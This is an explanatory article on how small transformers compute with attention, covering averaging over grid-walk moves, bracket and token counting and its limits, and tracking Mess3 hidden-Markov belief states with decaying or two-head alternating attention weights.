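Swapping two moves leaves the sum of the move codes unchanged, and the position codes stay with their positions, so the head's output should hardly change. The moves right, right, up, left have 12 distinct orders, which should all give nearly the same output. The stream after attention should take about three values, because it also contains the embedding of the last move, which can be right, up or left. Over seven moves, 16,384 sequences lead to only 64 locations, so the average discards most of the differences between inputs.

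Swapping two moves changes the output less when their weights are more even. Suppose a right move has weight 0.27 and a left move has weight 0.23. Together they contribute $0.04\,a_{\text{right}}$, and swapping them changes this to $-0.04\,a_{\text{right}}$. The estimated mean displacement moves by 0.08, about a third of the 0.25 in the example. A direct test would therefore compare both the outputs and the weights for different orders of the same moves.

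The derivation doesn't depend on where the walk must end, so the three variants should share the same representation after attention. The paper compares these representations using linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that is 1 when two sets of activations differ only by rotation and scale. Before the MLP, the similarity between well-trained models of different variants is 0.95 to 0.97, as high as between models of the same variant. It stays above 0.72 even for the single-layer models of the obstacle variant. After the MLP, similarity drops sharply, for example from 0.82 to 0.43 between the plain return walk and those single-layer obstacle models. The attention layer does the part of the task that all variants share, and the MLP adapts the result to each variant's endpoints and obstacles.

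The obstacle variant also shows that the average can contain more information than the next prediction requires. At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), obstacles block both sideways moves, and up and down are equally likely. The model could represent the three locations identically and predict just as well, but the stream after attention separates them. This requires no extra computation, because the head adds up the moves in the same way everywhere.

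The paper calls these coordinates a world model. Here the term describes something modest, because adding up the moves gives the exact location. The paper notes that processes with hidden states would be a harder test. Its experiments also didn't include walks longer than those in training.

For comparison, the paper reports results for 60 recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and update a hidden state. They reached almost the same loss as the transformer, and linear probes could recover the three coordinates from their hidden states. But the coordinates explained only 48 to 79 percent of the variance in those states, which also contain other information. The transformer has a separate stage for the coordinates, but good prediction on these walks doesn't require one. The paper attributes that stage to the architecture, because uniform attention makes the coordinates easy to compute.

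### Why an average is not a count

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) had found the same mechanism six years earlier, in transformers trained to predict which brackets could legally come next in a string (*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*). A closing bracket is legal only if an earlier bracket is still open. In their construction, the key matrix is zero, so all weights are equal. Each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1, so the head outputs the number of brackets still open divided by the length of the string. After "[ [ ]", this is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3.

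They then trained a model on strings that interleave two kinds of brackets, and it learned nearly the same solution. The attention weights were uniform, the value vectors of opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes, and the correlation between the attention output and the predicted ratio was about 0.99. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, the model got every prediction right in 93 percent of strings with 101 to 150 symbols. This model had no position codes, and adding codes for absolute position lowered the figure to 63 percent.

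The ratio works for brackets because only its sign matters, and a positive value means a bracket is still open. If the rules also forbid more than two open brackets at once, the ratio isn't enough. Another opening bracket is legal after "[" but not after "[ [", and the average is 1 in both cases. Without position codes, the model receives the same vectors for both strings and can't give different answers.

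*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) states that repeating a whole sequence doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged. For example, three of the four tokens in "a a b a" are "a", and when the sequence is written twice, six of the eight are. A head with equal weights outputs 0.75 for both, so the model also needs the length to turn that proportion into a count. The grid walkers get the length from their position codes.

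A start marker, a special token placed before every sequence, can also supply the length. With equal scores, a sequence of $t$ tokens now has $t + 1$ sources, so the marker's weight is $1/(t+1)$. Let the OV vector of "a" be (1, 0), that of "b" be (0, 0) and that of the marker be (0, 1). The outputs for the two sequences are then

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{5}, \tfrac{1}{5}\right) = (0.6,\ 0.2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\tfrac{6}{9}, \tfrac{1}{9}\right) \approx (0.667,\ 0.111).$$

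Dividing the first number by the second gives 3 and 6, the correct counts. This works because the marker occurs exactly once, so its share is the share of a single token. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) uses the same method to prove that a causal transformer can recover positions without any position codes. In its proof, all keys are equal, only the marker has a nonzero value, and an MLP inverts the marker's weight to obtain the position.

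A single neuron can compare a count with a threshold, although it can't divide. The quantity $0.6 - 3.5 \times 0.2$ is negative and $0.667 - 3.5 \times 0.111$ is positive, so a neuron with these coefficients distinguishes three from six. The same method would enforce a limit of two open brackets. Identifying the exact count takes more neurons, for example one per threshold, and the differences they must detect shrink as the sequence grows.

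A single layer still has limits even with a start marker. Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested models on bracket strings with a reset symbol, after which the model must ignore everything before it. A single-layer model would have to cancel the earlier brackets, but the reset symbol's score and OV vector don't depend on what precedes it. Single-layer models got 45 percent of the strings right without position codes and 56 percent with them. With two layers, both kinds of model reached 100 percent.

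### Counting with a large vocabulary

Counting one kind of token takes one direction in the stream, but a language model may need to count any of its tokens. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied this problem in *Counting in Small Transformers*. They trained models to give, for each token, the number of times it occurs in the sequence. For A, B, D, D, B, B, the answer is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The models had one layer and no position codes or causal mask. In the main experiments, the sequences had ten tokens from an alphabet of 32.

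One solution, which Behrens and colleagues call inventory-based counting, uses equal weights and leaves the comparison to the MLP. Each letter has its own direction in the stream, at right angles to all the others. Suppose the current letter is D, which occurs three times in the ten-token sequence, and B occurs four times. The average has a component of 0.3 along D and 0.4 along B. The current token's embedding, already in the stream, raises the D component to 1.3. The MLP has a neuron for each letter, which subtracts 1 from that letter's component and outputs zero if the result is negative. Only the neuron for D outputs a positive value, 0.3. Multiplying this by ten gives the count, which works only because every sequence has ten tokens.

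In a trained model of this kind, whose attention weights didn't depend on the tokens, each position's weight was about 0.16 on itself and about 0.09 on every other position, which is close to uniform. The drawback is size, since the stream needs 32 dimensions to keep the letters at right angles and the MLP needs 32 neurons.

The alternative, relation-based counting, compares tokens within the attention layer. If the current token gives equal scores to its own copies and to a start marker, and very low scores to everything else, the marker's weight is $1/(n+1)$ when the token occurs $n$ times. The weight is 1/2 for one occurrence and 1/4 for three, whichever letter the token is. The MLP then has to read only one direction, and Behrens and colleagues prove that one hidden neuron is enough. A trained model with two hidden neurons reached 99.9 percent accuracy. Unlike in this construction, its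 tokens gave less weight to their own copies than to other letters, but the marker's weight still indicated the count.

Without the marker, models with softmax attention came close to full accuracy only when both the stream and the MLP were at least as large as the alphabet. Behrens and colleagues attribute this to the rule that attention weights sum to one. A single direction could indicate the count for every letter only if every token's embedding included it. But if every source contributes the same amount along that direction, the weighted average is that amount, whatever the weights. Models without the softmax didn't have this constraint, so they could count with a single neuron and no marker.

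When the alphabet has more letters than the residual stream has dimensions, the letters' vectors can't all be at right angles, so each letter adds a little to the apparent counts of others. Small errors are harmless because counts are whole numbers, so an estimate of 3.2 still rounds to 3. Some of the models therefore counted almost perfectly with fewer than 32 dimensions. Longer sequences allow more possible counts, which leaves less room for error between them.

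Yehudai and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of dimensions, counting from a uniform average must fail on some inputs, with an error that grows at least as fast as the square root of the sequence length. Language models, including those of Elhage and colleagues, normally have far more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions.

A head can avoid the interference by attending only to copies of the current token. If there are $n$ copies, each has a weight of $1/n$, and the MLP must invert this weight to find $n$. The weights for counts of 1 and 2 are 1 and 0.5, but those for 99 and 100 differ by only about 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that an MLP precise enough to separate all the counts must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. This method works with any vocabulary, but a model of fixed size cannot use it for arbitrarily long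 sequences.

A stricter limit applies to a single layer that must report how often the most frequent token occurs, since it must at least detect whether any token occurs twice. If each half of the sequence contains only distinct tokens, a repeated token must appear in both halves. To detect one, the last position needs a record of the entire first half, which it can receive only through the heads' outputs. The product of the number of heads, the dimension and the bits of precision must therefore grow with the vocabulary size or the sequence length, whichever is smaller. A larger MLP doesn't help, because the information is lost before it reaches the MLP.

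These limits apply to particular constructions or to single layers, and transformers in general can express much more. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Kozachinskiy et al., 2025) proves that transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether the square of one count exceeds the product of two others. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

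Yehudai and colleagues tested how well models learn to count, using models with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions and vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. The error rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than always guessing the average count. More dimensions, layers or heads delayed this but didn't prevent it. The paper describes a sharp transition where the vocabulary size equals the number of dimensions, but its description of the curves suggests that performance declines more gradually and that models lose the ability to count completely only well past that point. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed on longer ones.

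They then asked four language models from 2024, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, to count tokens without intermediate steps. All four made larger errors on longer sequences. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training emphasized code, mathematics or synthetic data, did much better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, so training data matters as well as architecture. Yehudai and colleagues left much larger models to future work.

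There is some evidence of counting in a language model's first attention layer, where heads read token embeddings directly, as in a one-layer model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small's attention heads for features that simple rules could describe. In one first-layer head, they found a feature that tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. They interpret it as a counting rule and point to constructions in which a start token takes up the rest of the weight.

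The examples don't show whether the feature tracks the number of times "games" occurs or its proportion of the context. Suppose each "games" has an exponentiated score of 1 and all other sources together have 4. The weight on "games" is then 1/5 for one occurrence, 2/6 for two and 3/7 for three, wherever the 4 comes from. If most of the 4 comes from the start token, adding unrelated text would barely change the weight, and the feature would track the count. If it comes from the other words, the same text would lower the weight, and the feature would track the proportion.

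## Weights that fall with distance: tracking a hidden state

Equal weights suit the grid walks because only further steps can change the location. When a data source also changes in ways the tokens don't reveal, an old token is weaker evidence about the present than a recent one. Piotrowski and colleagues chose a source of this kind that is simple enough for its equations alone to determine how fast the weights should fall with distance.

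### Mess3 and its belief states

A hidden Markov model generates tokens from a state that an observer never sees. At each step the state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the model emits a token. Mess3 has three states, 1, 2 and 3, whose main tokens are 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The state moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and stays the same with probability $1-2x$. The new state then emits its main token with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two tokens with probability $\beta = (1-\alpha)/2$. When $\alpha = 1/3$, the tokens carry no information about the state, and when $\alpha < 1/3$, a state's main token is its least likely one.

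When $x$ is at most 1/3, we can equivalently say that the process leaves the state unchanged with probability $1-3x$ and otherwise draws a new state, with equal chances for all three. At $x = 0.15$, it draws a new state 45 percent of the time, and a third of those draws return the old state, so the total probability of staying is 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.7, which equals $1-2x$.

The best possible predictor of such a process keeps a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far. Before any token, the belief is the stationary distribution $\pi$, the long-run share of time spent in each state, which for Mess3 is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Let $T^{(z)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting token $z$. Bayes' rule turns a belief $\eta$, written as a row vector, into

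$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries above it.

For Mess3 this update has two stages. The observer first moves the belief towards $\pi$, because the state may have changed since the last token. This multiplies the belief's distance from $\pi$ by $\zeta = 1-3x$. The observer then multiplies each entry of the belief by the probability that the corresponding state emits the new token, and rescales the result to sum to 1. The table shows this update for the tokens 0, 1, 1 at $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, where $\zeta = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

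| Token | Belief just before the token | Belief after the token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| 1 | (0.480, 0.260, 0.260) | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) |
| 1 | (0.324, 0.432, 0.244) | (0.174, 0.695, 0.131) |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences gives a fractal. In earlier work, Simplex, Riechers and Shai's research organization, found that the residual streams of transformers trained on Mess3 form the same pattern, although the training data are only strings of tokens.

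### Why one layer can't run the exact update

Each row of the table starts from the result of the row above. A recurrent network could work the same way, with one update per token. An attention layer processes all positions at once, and each position's OV vector depends only on that position and its token, so it can't contain the belief that the earlier tokens produced.

Some algebra shows what goes missing. Let $\delta_j$ be the amount by which the belief in state $j$ exceeds 1/3 just before a token arrives. Let $c_j$ be the amount by which it would exceed 1/3 if that token were the only evidence. For token 0 at $\alpha = 0.6$, $c$ is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) minus (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), or (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). For Mess3, Bayes' rule then becomes

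$$\eta'_j = \frac{\tfrac13 + \delta_j + c_j + 3\,\delta_j c_j}{1 + 3\sum_k \delta_k c_k}.$$

Without the products of $\delta$ and $c$, the new belief would be $\tfrac13 + \delta_j + c_j$, a plain sum of old and new evidence. The products make the effect of a token depend on the tokens before it. For the second token in the table, the plain sum gives state 2 a probability of 0.527, and the exact rule gives 0.513.

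A head could supply some of these products by making its weights depend on the tokens, as the skip-trigram heads do. For example, it could give an earlier 0 more weight when the current token is also 0. Piotrowski and colleagues leave this possibility out of their theory, which is reasonable because the weights in their trained models hardly depend on the tokens.

### One correction per token

What remains without the products is the constrained belief update. It starts from the stationary distribution and adds a separate correction for each token so far:

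$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s \le d} \big(\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big).$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, and $\Pr(S_d \mid z_s)$ is the belief about that state of an observer who knows only the token at position $s$. Simplex describes the result as the belief an observer would reach by only adding up contributions from individual positions, without considering the sequence as a whole.

The observer's single token is evidence about the state at the time it appeared. It is still evidence about the current state only if no fresh draw has happened since, and the probability of that is $\zeta$ for each step. A correction from $d-s$ steps back is therefore the original correction times $\zeta^{d-s}$:

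$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s \le d} \zeta^{d-s}\, c(z_s), \qquad c(z) = \frac{\pi T^{(z)}}{\pi T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}} - \pi.$$

$\zeta$ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix $T$, the sum of the three matrices $T^{(z)}$. Multiplying the belief by $T^n$ moves it forward $n$ steps and multiplies any deviation from $\pi$ by $\zeta^n$. The same formula holds when $x$ is above 1/3, where the description by fresh draws no longer applies.

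For the tokens 0, 1, 1 the sum works out as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary distribution | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Token 0, two steps back, times 0.3025 | 0.081 | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| Token 1, one step back, times 0.55 | −0.073 | 0.147 | −0.073 |
| Token 1, current, times 1 | −0.133 | 0.267 | −0.133 |
| Constrained belief | 0.207 | 0.706 | 0.086 |
| Exact belief | 0.174 | 0.695 | 0.131 |

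The two beliefs have the same most likely state and give it roughly the same probability. The constrained belief gives too low a probability to state 3, which neither observed token supports.

Piotrowski and colleagues also write the correction in a shorter form, which they present in an appendix as equivalent for processes like Mess3. The shorter form divides each row of $T^{(z)}$ by its own sum before averaging over the rows. This treats the three previous states as equally likely even after the token has appeared, although the token is also evidence about the previous state. After a single 0, the first entry is 0.522 instead of 0.6. The correction points in the same direction but is only 71 percent as long. Every correction shrinks by this same factor, so the predictions below about directions and ratios don't change.

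The size does matter for how good the approximation is. At $\alpha = 0.8$ and $x = 0.15$, after the tokens 0, 0, the constrained belief is (1.057, −0.028, −0.028). These can't be probabilities. The exact belief is (0.920, 0.040, 0.040). Two strong pieces of evidence for the same state overlap, and a plain sum counts the overlap twice. (With the shorter form, it takes three equal tokens to push an entry below zero.)

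At $x = 0.15$, no sequence of any length can push an entry below zero if $\alpha$ is between 0.183 and 0.633. For $\alpha$ above 1/3, a state's entry is lowest when its main token never appears. Every token then subtracts $\tfrac13 - \beta$, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with the token's distance. These factors sum to at most $1/(1-\zeta) = 1/(3x)$, so the entry stays at or above zero if $\tfrac13 - \beta \le x$, or equivalently $\alpha \le \tfrac13 + 2x$. For $\alpha$ below 1/3, the worst case is a run of the state's own main token, and the entry stays at or above zero if $\alpha \ge \tfrac13 - x$.

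Piotrowski and colleagues report that the constrained beliefs closely match the trained models for $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.6, with deviations growing gradually outside that range. The limits of 0.183 and 0.633 are close to the ends of this range and may explain the deviations, but they don't offer this explanation. The limits also change with $x$, and the upper one would be about 0.73 with the shorter form of the correction. In addition, the residual stream doesn't have to stay inside the triangle. The more general reason to expect deviations is that the neglected products grow as the tokens become more informative, so a head that only adds corrections becomes a worse starting point for the MLP.

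### From the corrections to the head

The derivation of the head rests on one assumption, that some linear map $f$ takes the residual stream after attention to the constrained belief, measured from $\pi$. Since the stream is the embedding plus the head's output, this means

$$f(x_d) + \sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\, f(v_s) = \sum_{s \le d} \zeta^{d-s}\, c(z_s).$$

Both sides are sums with one term per source. If the weights don't depend on the tokens, replacing the token at an earlier position $s$ changes only the term for $s$ on each side, so the two changes must be equal. This fixes the differences between the OV vectors of different tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues go slightly further and equate the whole terms, which rules out a shared offset:

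$$A_{d,s}\, f(v_s) = \zeta^{d-s}\, c(z_s) \quad \text{for } s < d.$$

The OV vector doesn't depend on the destination, so the attention weight alone has to produce the factor $\zeta^{d-s}$. When the destination moves $m$ positions further on, the weight of an earlier source must fall by $\zeta^m$:

$$A_{d+m,s} = \zeta^m A_{d,s}.$$

At $x = 0.15$, each further step should reduce the weight to 55 percent of its previous value. At $x = 0.05$, where the state changes rarely, each step should reduce it only to 85 percent. At $x = 1/3$, the process draws a fresh state at every step, so $\zeta$ is zero and earlier tokens are useless. Above 1/3, $\zeta$ is negative, and a single head can't reproduce the pattern because its weights are never negative. The parameter $\alpha$, which sets how informative the tokens are, doesn't appear in the rule. It should affect the lengths of the vectors but not the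 rate at which the attention weights fall.

Setting $d = s+1$ gives the OV vectors:

$$f(v_s) = \frac{\zeta}{A_{s+1,s}}\, c(z_s).$$

All OV vectors of one token should be parallel, regardless of position. A source that gets a larger weight from the next position should have a proportionally shorter vector, since only the product of weight and vector affects the belief.

For the current token, the embedding and the share that the position gives to itself must together add up to the full correction, $f(x_d) + A_{d,d} f(v_d) = c(z_d)$. Inserting the OV vector gives

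$$f(x_s) = \left(1 - \frac{\zeta A_{s,s}}{A_{s+1,s}}\right) c(z_s),$$

so the embeddings should be parallel to the OV vectors as well.

Mess3 is convenient here because all its corrections shrink at the same rate. The transition matrix of a general hidden Markov model has several different eigenvalues besides 1, and each sets how fast one component of the correction shrinks. Some components therefore fade faster than others, so the correction changes direction as the token gets further away. A single head can't reproduce this change because it can only rescale an OV vector, whose direction is fixed.

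The constrained update fails completely on some processes. Suppose a source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who knows only one of the random bits learns nothing about the third, so each bit's separate correction for the third is zero, even though the two together determine it.

### Fitting the weights to a sum of one

The coefficients in the constrained update, 1, 0.55, 0.3025 and so on, sum to 1 at the first position, 1.55 at the second and 1.85 at the third, and their total approaches 2.22. Attention weights always sum to 1, so the simplest way for a head to imitate the coefficients is to divide them by their total.

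| Destination | Weight on source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.645 | | |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.297 | 0.540 | |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.150 | 0.272 | 0.495 |

Within each row, every weight is 0.55 times the one to its right. But the derived rule applies to columns, and these weights satisfy it only approximately. From destination 2 to destination 3, the weight on source 1 falls to 0.46 of its value rather than 0.55, because the normalizing total also grows. The next ratio is 0.50, and by destination 10 the ratio is 0.549.

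Longer OV vectors can make up for the division only if the total is the same for all destinations, because each source has one OV vector for all the destinations that read it. From about the fifth position, the total is within 5 percent of its limit, so the conflict occurs only at the start of the sequence.

The conflict can be avoided. The rule for the weights applies only to sources before the destination, so a position's weight on itself can make up the difference.

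For example, each position after the first could put a weight of 0.2475 on its predecessor, with the weight multiplied by 0.55 for each further step back. The rule would then hold exactly, and the weight a position puts on itself would fall from about 0.75 at the second position towards 0.45 at later ones.

### What the trained models contain

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate model for each pair of $\alpha$ and $x$ in a sweep. Each model had a single layer with one or two heads, an MLP with 256 neurons and no start token. Training used about 15 million tokens, in batches of 128, with the Adam optimizer and a learning rate of 0.0001. They then ran all 88,572 possible sequences of up to ten tokens through the models and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations vary most.

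The main predictions held for the model trained at $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. The attention weights were nearly independent of the tokens and fell with distance at close to the predicted rate. The OV vectors formed three tight clusters, one per token, at the corners of a triangle. The embeddings were parallel to them and close to the origin. After attention, the residual stream formed a fractal that closely resembled the constrained beliefs and looked different from the exact ones.

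The weight $A_{2,1}$, from the second position to the first, was considerably larger than the weights from later positions to the positions immediately before them, which were all similar. The OV vectors at position 1 were correspondingly shorter than the rest. Normalized geometric weights follow the same pattern. In the table above, the weight on the preceding position is 0.355 for destination 2, then 0.297 and 0.272, and it settles at 0.2475.

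The clearest failure is at the first two positions, where the embeddings lie on the predicted line but point in the opposite direction. Piotrowski and colleagues say they don't know why. With normalized geometric weights, the formula for the embeddings gives −0.55 times the correction at position 1, −0.20 at position 2 and −0.09 at position 3, then approaches zero. This agrees with embeddings close to the origin. It also means that only the first two are large enough for a wrong sign to be easy to notice, and they occur where the sum-to-one rule disturbs the geometric pattern most.

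If the OV vectors are right and an embedding has the wrong sign, the residual stream at that position can't match the constrained belief. At position 1, where there is only one token to represent, the stream would still point in the right direction. The MLP could correct an error in its length there, since only three inputs are possible, but Piotrowski and colleagues don't test this.

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. The rate at which attention falls is the strongest, because the prediction comes from $x$ alone, with nothing fitted to the trained model. The lengths of the OV vectors can be predicted only after the attention weights have been measured, so they test how weight and length are related. In the February 2025 version of the paper, the fractals are compared only by placing plots side by side, sometimes after a slight rotation. Simplex calls the match after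 attention good but not perfect.

### How the MLP bends the result

After the MLP, the activations look like the exact belief states. Since the MLP gets no further evidence from the context, it can only move the points it receives. Piotrowski and colleagues describe its effect as a continuous warping that stretches some regions of the triangle and compresses others while keeping distinct regions apart. In the example, it has to move (0.207, 0.706, 0.086) to (0.174, 0.695, 0.131).

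The exact belief improves prediction only slightly. It gives probabilities of 0.298, 0.413 and 0.289 that the next token is 0, 1 or 2. The constrained belief would give 0.306, 0.415 and 0.279, increasing the expected loss on that token by about 0.0003 nats. The final activations still resemble the exact beliefs, which suggests that training responds even to differences this small, at least when summed over many sequences. Because the difference is so small, a low loss is poor evidence of which belief a model uses.

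The constrained belief doesn't always contain enough information to recover the exact one. The table compares two sequences at $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$.

| Tokens | Constrained belief | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | (0.464, 0.472, 0.064) | (0.441, 0.412, 0.147) |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | (0.472, 0.464, 0.064) | (0.412, 0.441, 0.147) |

The constrained beliefs are almost identical, and each puts slightly more probability on the wrong one of the first two states. An MLP that received only these points would have to reverse their order and move them further apart. This task would be much easier if the stream also encoded which token came last.

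The stream can hold such information because its activations vary in more than the two dimensions that the flat belief triangle needs. At these settings, the first two principal components explain 89 percent of the variance after attention, and a third adds almost 10 percent. After the MLP, the first two explain 77 percent and the first three 98 percent. Piotrowski and colleagues leave to future work a full mathematical description of the MLP's mapping and the question of why gradient descent arrives at this solution.

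### Deeper models on hidden-state data

A model with more layers does not have to turn separate corrections into exact beliefs in a single MLP. In the ICML 2025 version of their paper, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to these models and report that later layers refine the first layer's output.

Extra depth also makes the exact update easier to run in parallel. Before rescaling, the belief is $\pi$ times a product of matrices, one per token, and the multiplications can be grouped in any way as long as the matrices stay in sequence. A network could multiply neighboring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes five rounds for 20 tokens instead of 20 rounds.

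Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, found that a deep model collects its context gradually. They trained a transformer with 16 layers of 16 heads on a mixture of hidden Markov models, so it had to infer both the hidden state and the task, meaning which hidden Markov model had generated the text. They then tested how well they could use each layer's activations to identify the tokens 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 positions back. Accuracy was lower for more distant tokens. For each distance, it rose and then fell through the layers, peaking in later layers for more distant tokens. The hidden state became identifiable in earlier layers than the task.

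Hao and colleagues also prove that a transformer can approximate a broad class of hidden Markov models using only the last $L$ tokens. The required $L$ is proportional to $\gamma^{-4}\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, $d$ is the rank of the transitions and $\gamma$ measures how well beliefs can be distinguished from single tokens. Their construction uses on the order of $\ln L + T$ layers, and part of the error shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. The bound on $L$ is a worst case. For Mess3 at $\alpha = 0.6$, $\gamma$ is about 0.4, so $\gamma^{-4}$ is about 39, which is then multiplied by the logarithm and an unknown constant. Yet at $x = 0.15$, a token's correction falls below 1 percent of its original size after only eight steps.

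*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) measures how accurate such models become. Its task is harder than Mess3 because each sequence comes from a new, randomly drawn hidden Markov model with five states and five tokens. A header at the start of each sequence describes that model's probabilities, and the transformer has to read and apply them because it can't store one decay rate in its weights. A transformer with nine layers and 2.68 million parameters, trained on sequences with 20 observations, matched the entropy of the exact Bayesian answer to within 0.000075 bits on average.

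Different predictions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. They report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These figures are inconsistent, because by Pinsker's inequality a divergence that small allows an average total variation distance of at most 0.0074, but either figure would indicate a close match.

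The extreme precision depends on the set-up. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of architectures, a transformer with 2.7 million parameters had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the first model. They attribute the difference to the first model being optimized for the task. Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state token by token, did better than the transformer, with an error of 0.024 bits. Recurrence alone wasn't enough, even though it seems a natural fit for a recursive problem. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, had an error of 0.41 bits, no better than an MLP that received the whole context at once.

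On sequences longer than those in training, the nine-layer transformer's error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues see the smooth increase, with no jump at 20, as strong evidence that the model learned a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. But in a process that keeps changing state at random, old errors in a belief fade along with old evidence, so a true recursion should be about as accurate at step 50 as at step 20. The error instead grew almost 400-fold, which suggests that the model learned something less than a true recursion.

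They also trained a version without attention in the top two layers. Its error was still only 0.0016 bits at 20 observations, but it rose to 0.56 bits at 30 and 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, the largest possible entropy for five tokens is 2.32 bits.

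## Signed weights from several heads

Attention weights can't be negative, so a head can weaken the evidence from an old token but can't reverse it. Mess3 requires this reversal when $x > 1/3$, because $\zeta$ is then negative and a token's correction changes sign with every step.

### Evidence that changes sign

At $x = 0.5$ the process always moves to one of the other two states, with equal probability. Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and the token 0 appears, which makes state 1 the most likely state. One step later state 1 is the least likely, because the process must have left whatever state it was in.

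| Steps since the token 0 | Belief from that token alone | Factor on the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.35, 0.35) | −0.125 |

With one head, a source that moves the residual stream away from state 1 at the next position also does so at every later position, because its OV vector is fixed and its attention weight is positive.

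Two heads add $A^{(1)}_{d,s} v^{(1)}_s + A^{(2)}_{d,s} v^{(2)}_s$. If their OV vectors point in opposite directions, the sum can point either way, depending on which head gives the source more weight. In the solution that Piotrowski and colleagues derive, the first head attends at even distances and the second at odd distances:

$$A^{(1)}_{d,s} f(v^{(1)}_s) = |\zeta|^{d-s}\, c(z_s) \ \ (d-s \text{ even}), \qquad A^{(2)}_{d,s} f(v^{(2)}_s) = -|\zeta|^{d-s}\, c(z_s) \ \ (d-s \text{ odd}).$$

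As the destination moves on, each head reads a given source only at every second position. In those two steps the required factor shrinks by $\zeta^2$, so the weights must obey

$$A^{(h)}_{d+2,s} = \zeta^2 A^{(h)}_{d,s}.$$

At $x = 0.5$, $\zeta^2$ is one quarter. The table below gives one set of weights that works far from the start of a sequence. Lengths of OV vectors are in units of the token's correction. The first head's vector has length 4/3, and the second head's has length 2/3 and points in the opposite direction.

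| Distance | Head 1 weight | Head 1 adds | Head 2 weight | Head 2 adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

Each head's weights sum to 1 over all distances. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but the zeros aren't essential. If the first head gives some weight to an odd distance, the second can give slightly more, because only the difference between their contributions matters.

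Position codes alone can separate even from odd distances. Suppose the same component of the query and the key is $g$ at even positions and $-g$ at odd ones. The product of the two components is then $g^2$ when the distance is even and $-g^2$ when it is odd. If this adds 3 to the score at even distances and subtracts 3 at odd ones, the weights at even distances grow by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400, relative to those at odd distances. Reversing the sign of the query component produces a head that gives more weight to odd distances.

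### Training with one head and with two

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-head and two-head models across their sweep of $x$ and $\alpha$. Above $x = 1/3$, the one-head models represented the belief geometry incompletely and predicted less well. The two-head models learned the predicted solution. Their two heads' OV vectors pointed in opposite directions, and the heads' attention patterns, averaged over all sequences, combined into the alternating pattern.

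They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's predictions and the optimal ones, varying the number of heads and layers. One layer with two heads was enough for a low divergence at every setting they tried. At $x = 0.5$, the two-head model's geometry closely resembles that of the exact belief states, while the one-head model's does not.

In the two-head solution, with $\alpha = 0.6$, five principal components are needed to explain 98 percent of the variance after attention, compared with three in the solution at $x = 0.15$. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that the alternating corrections may be the reason.

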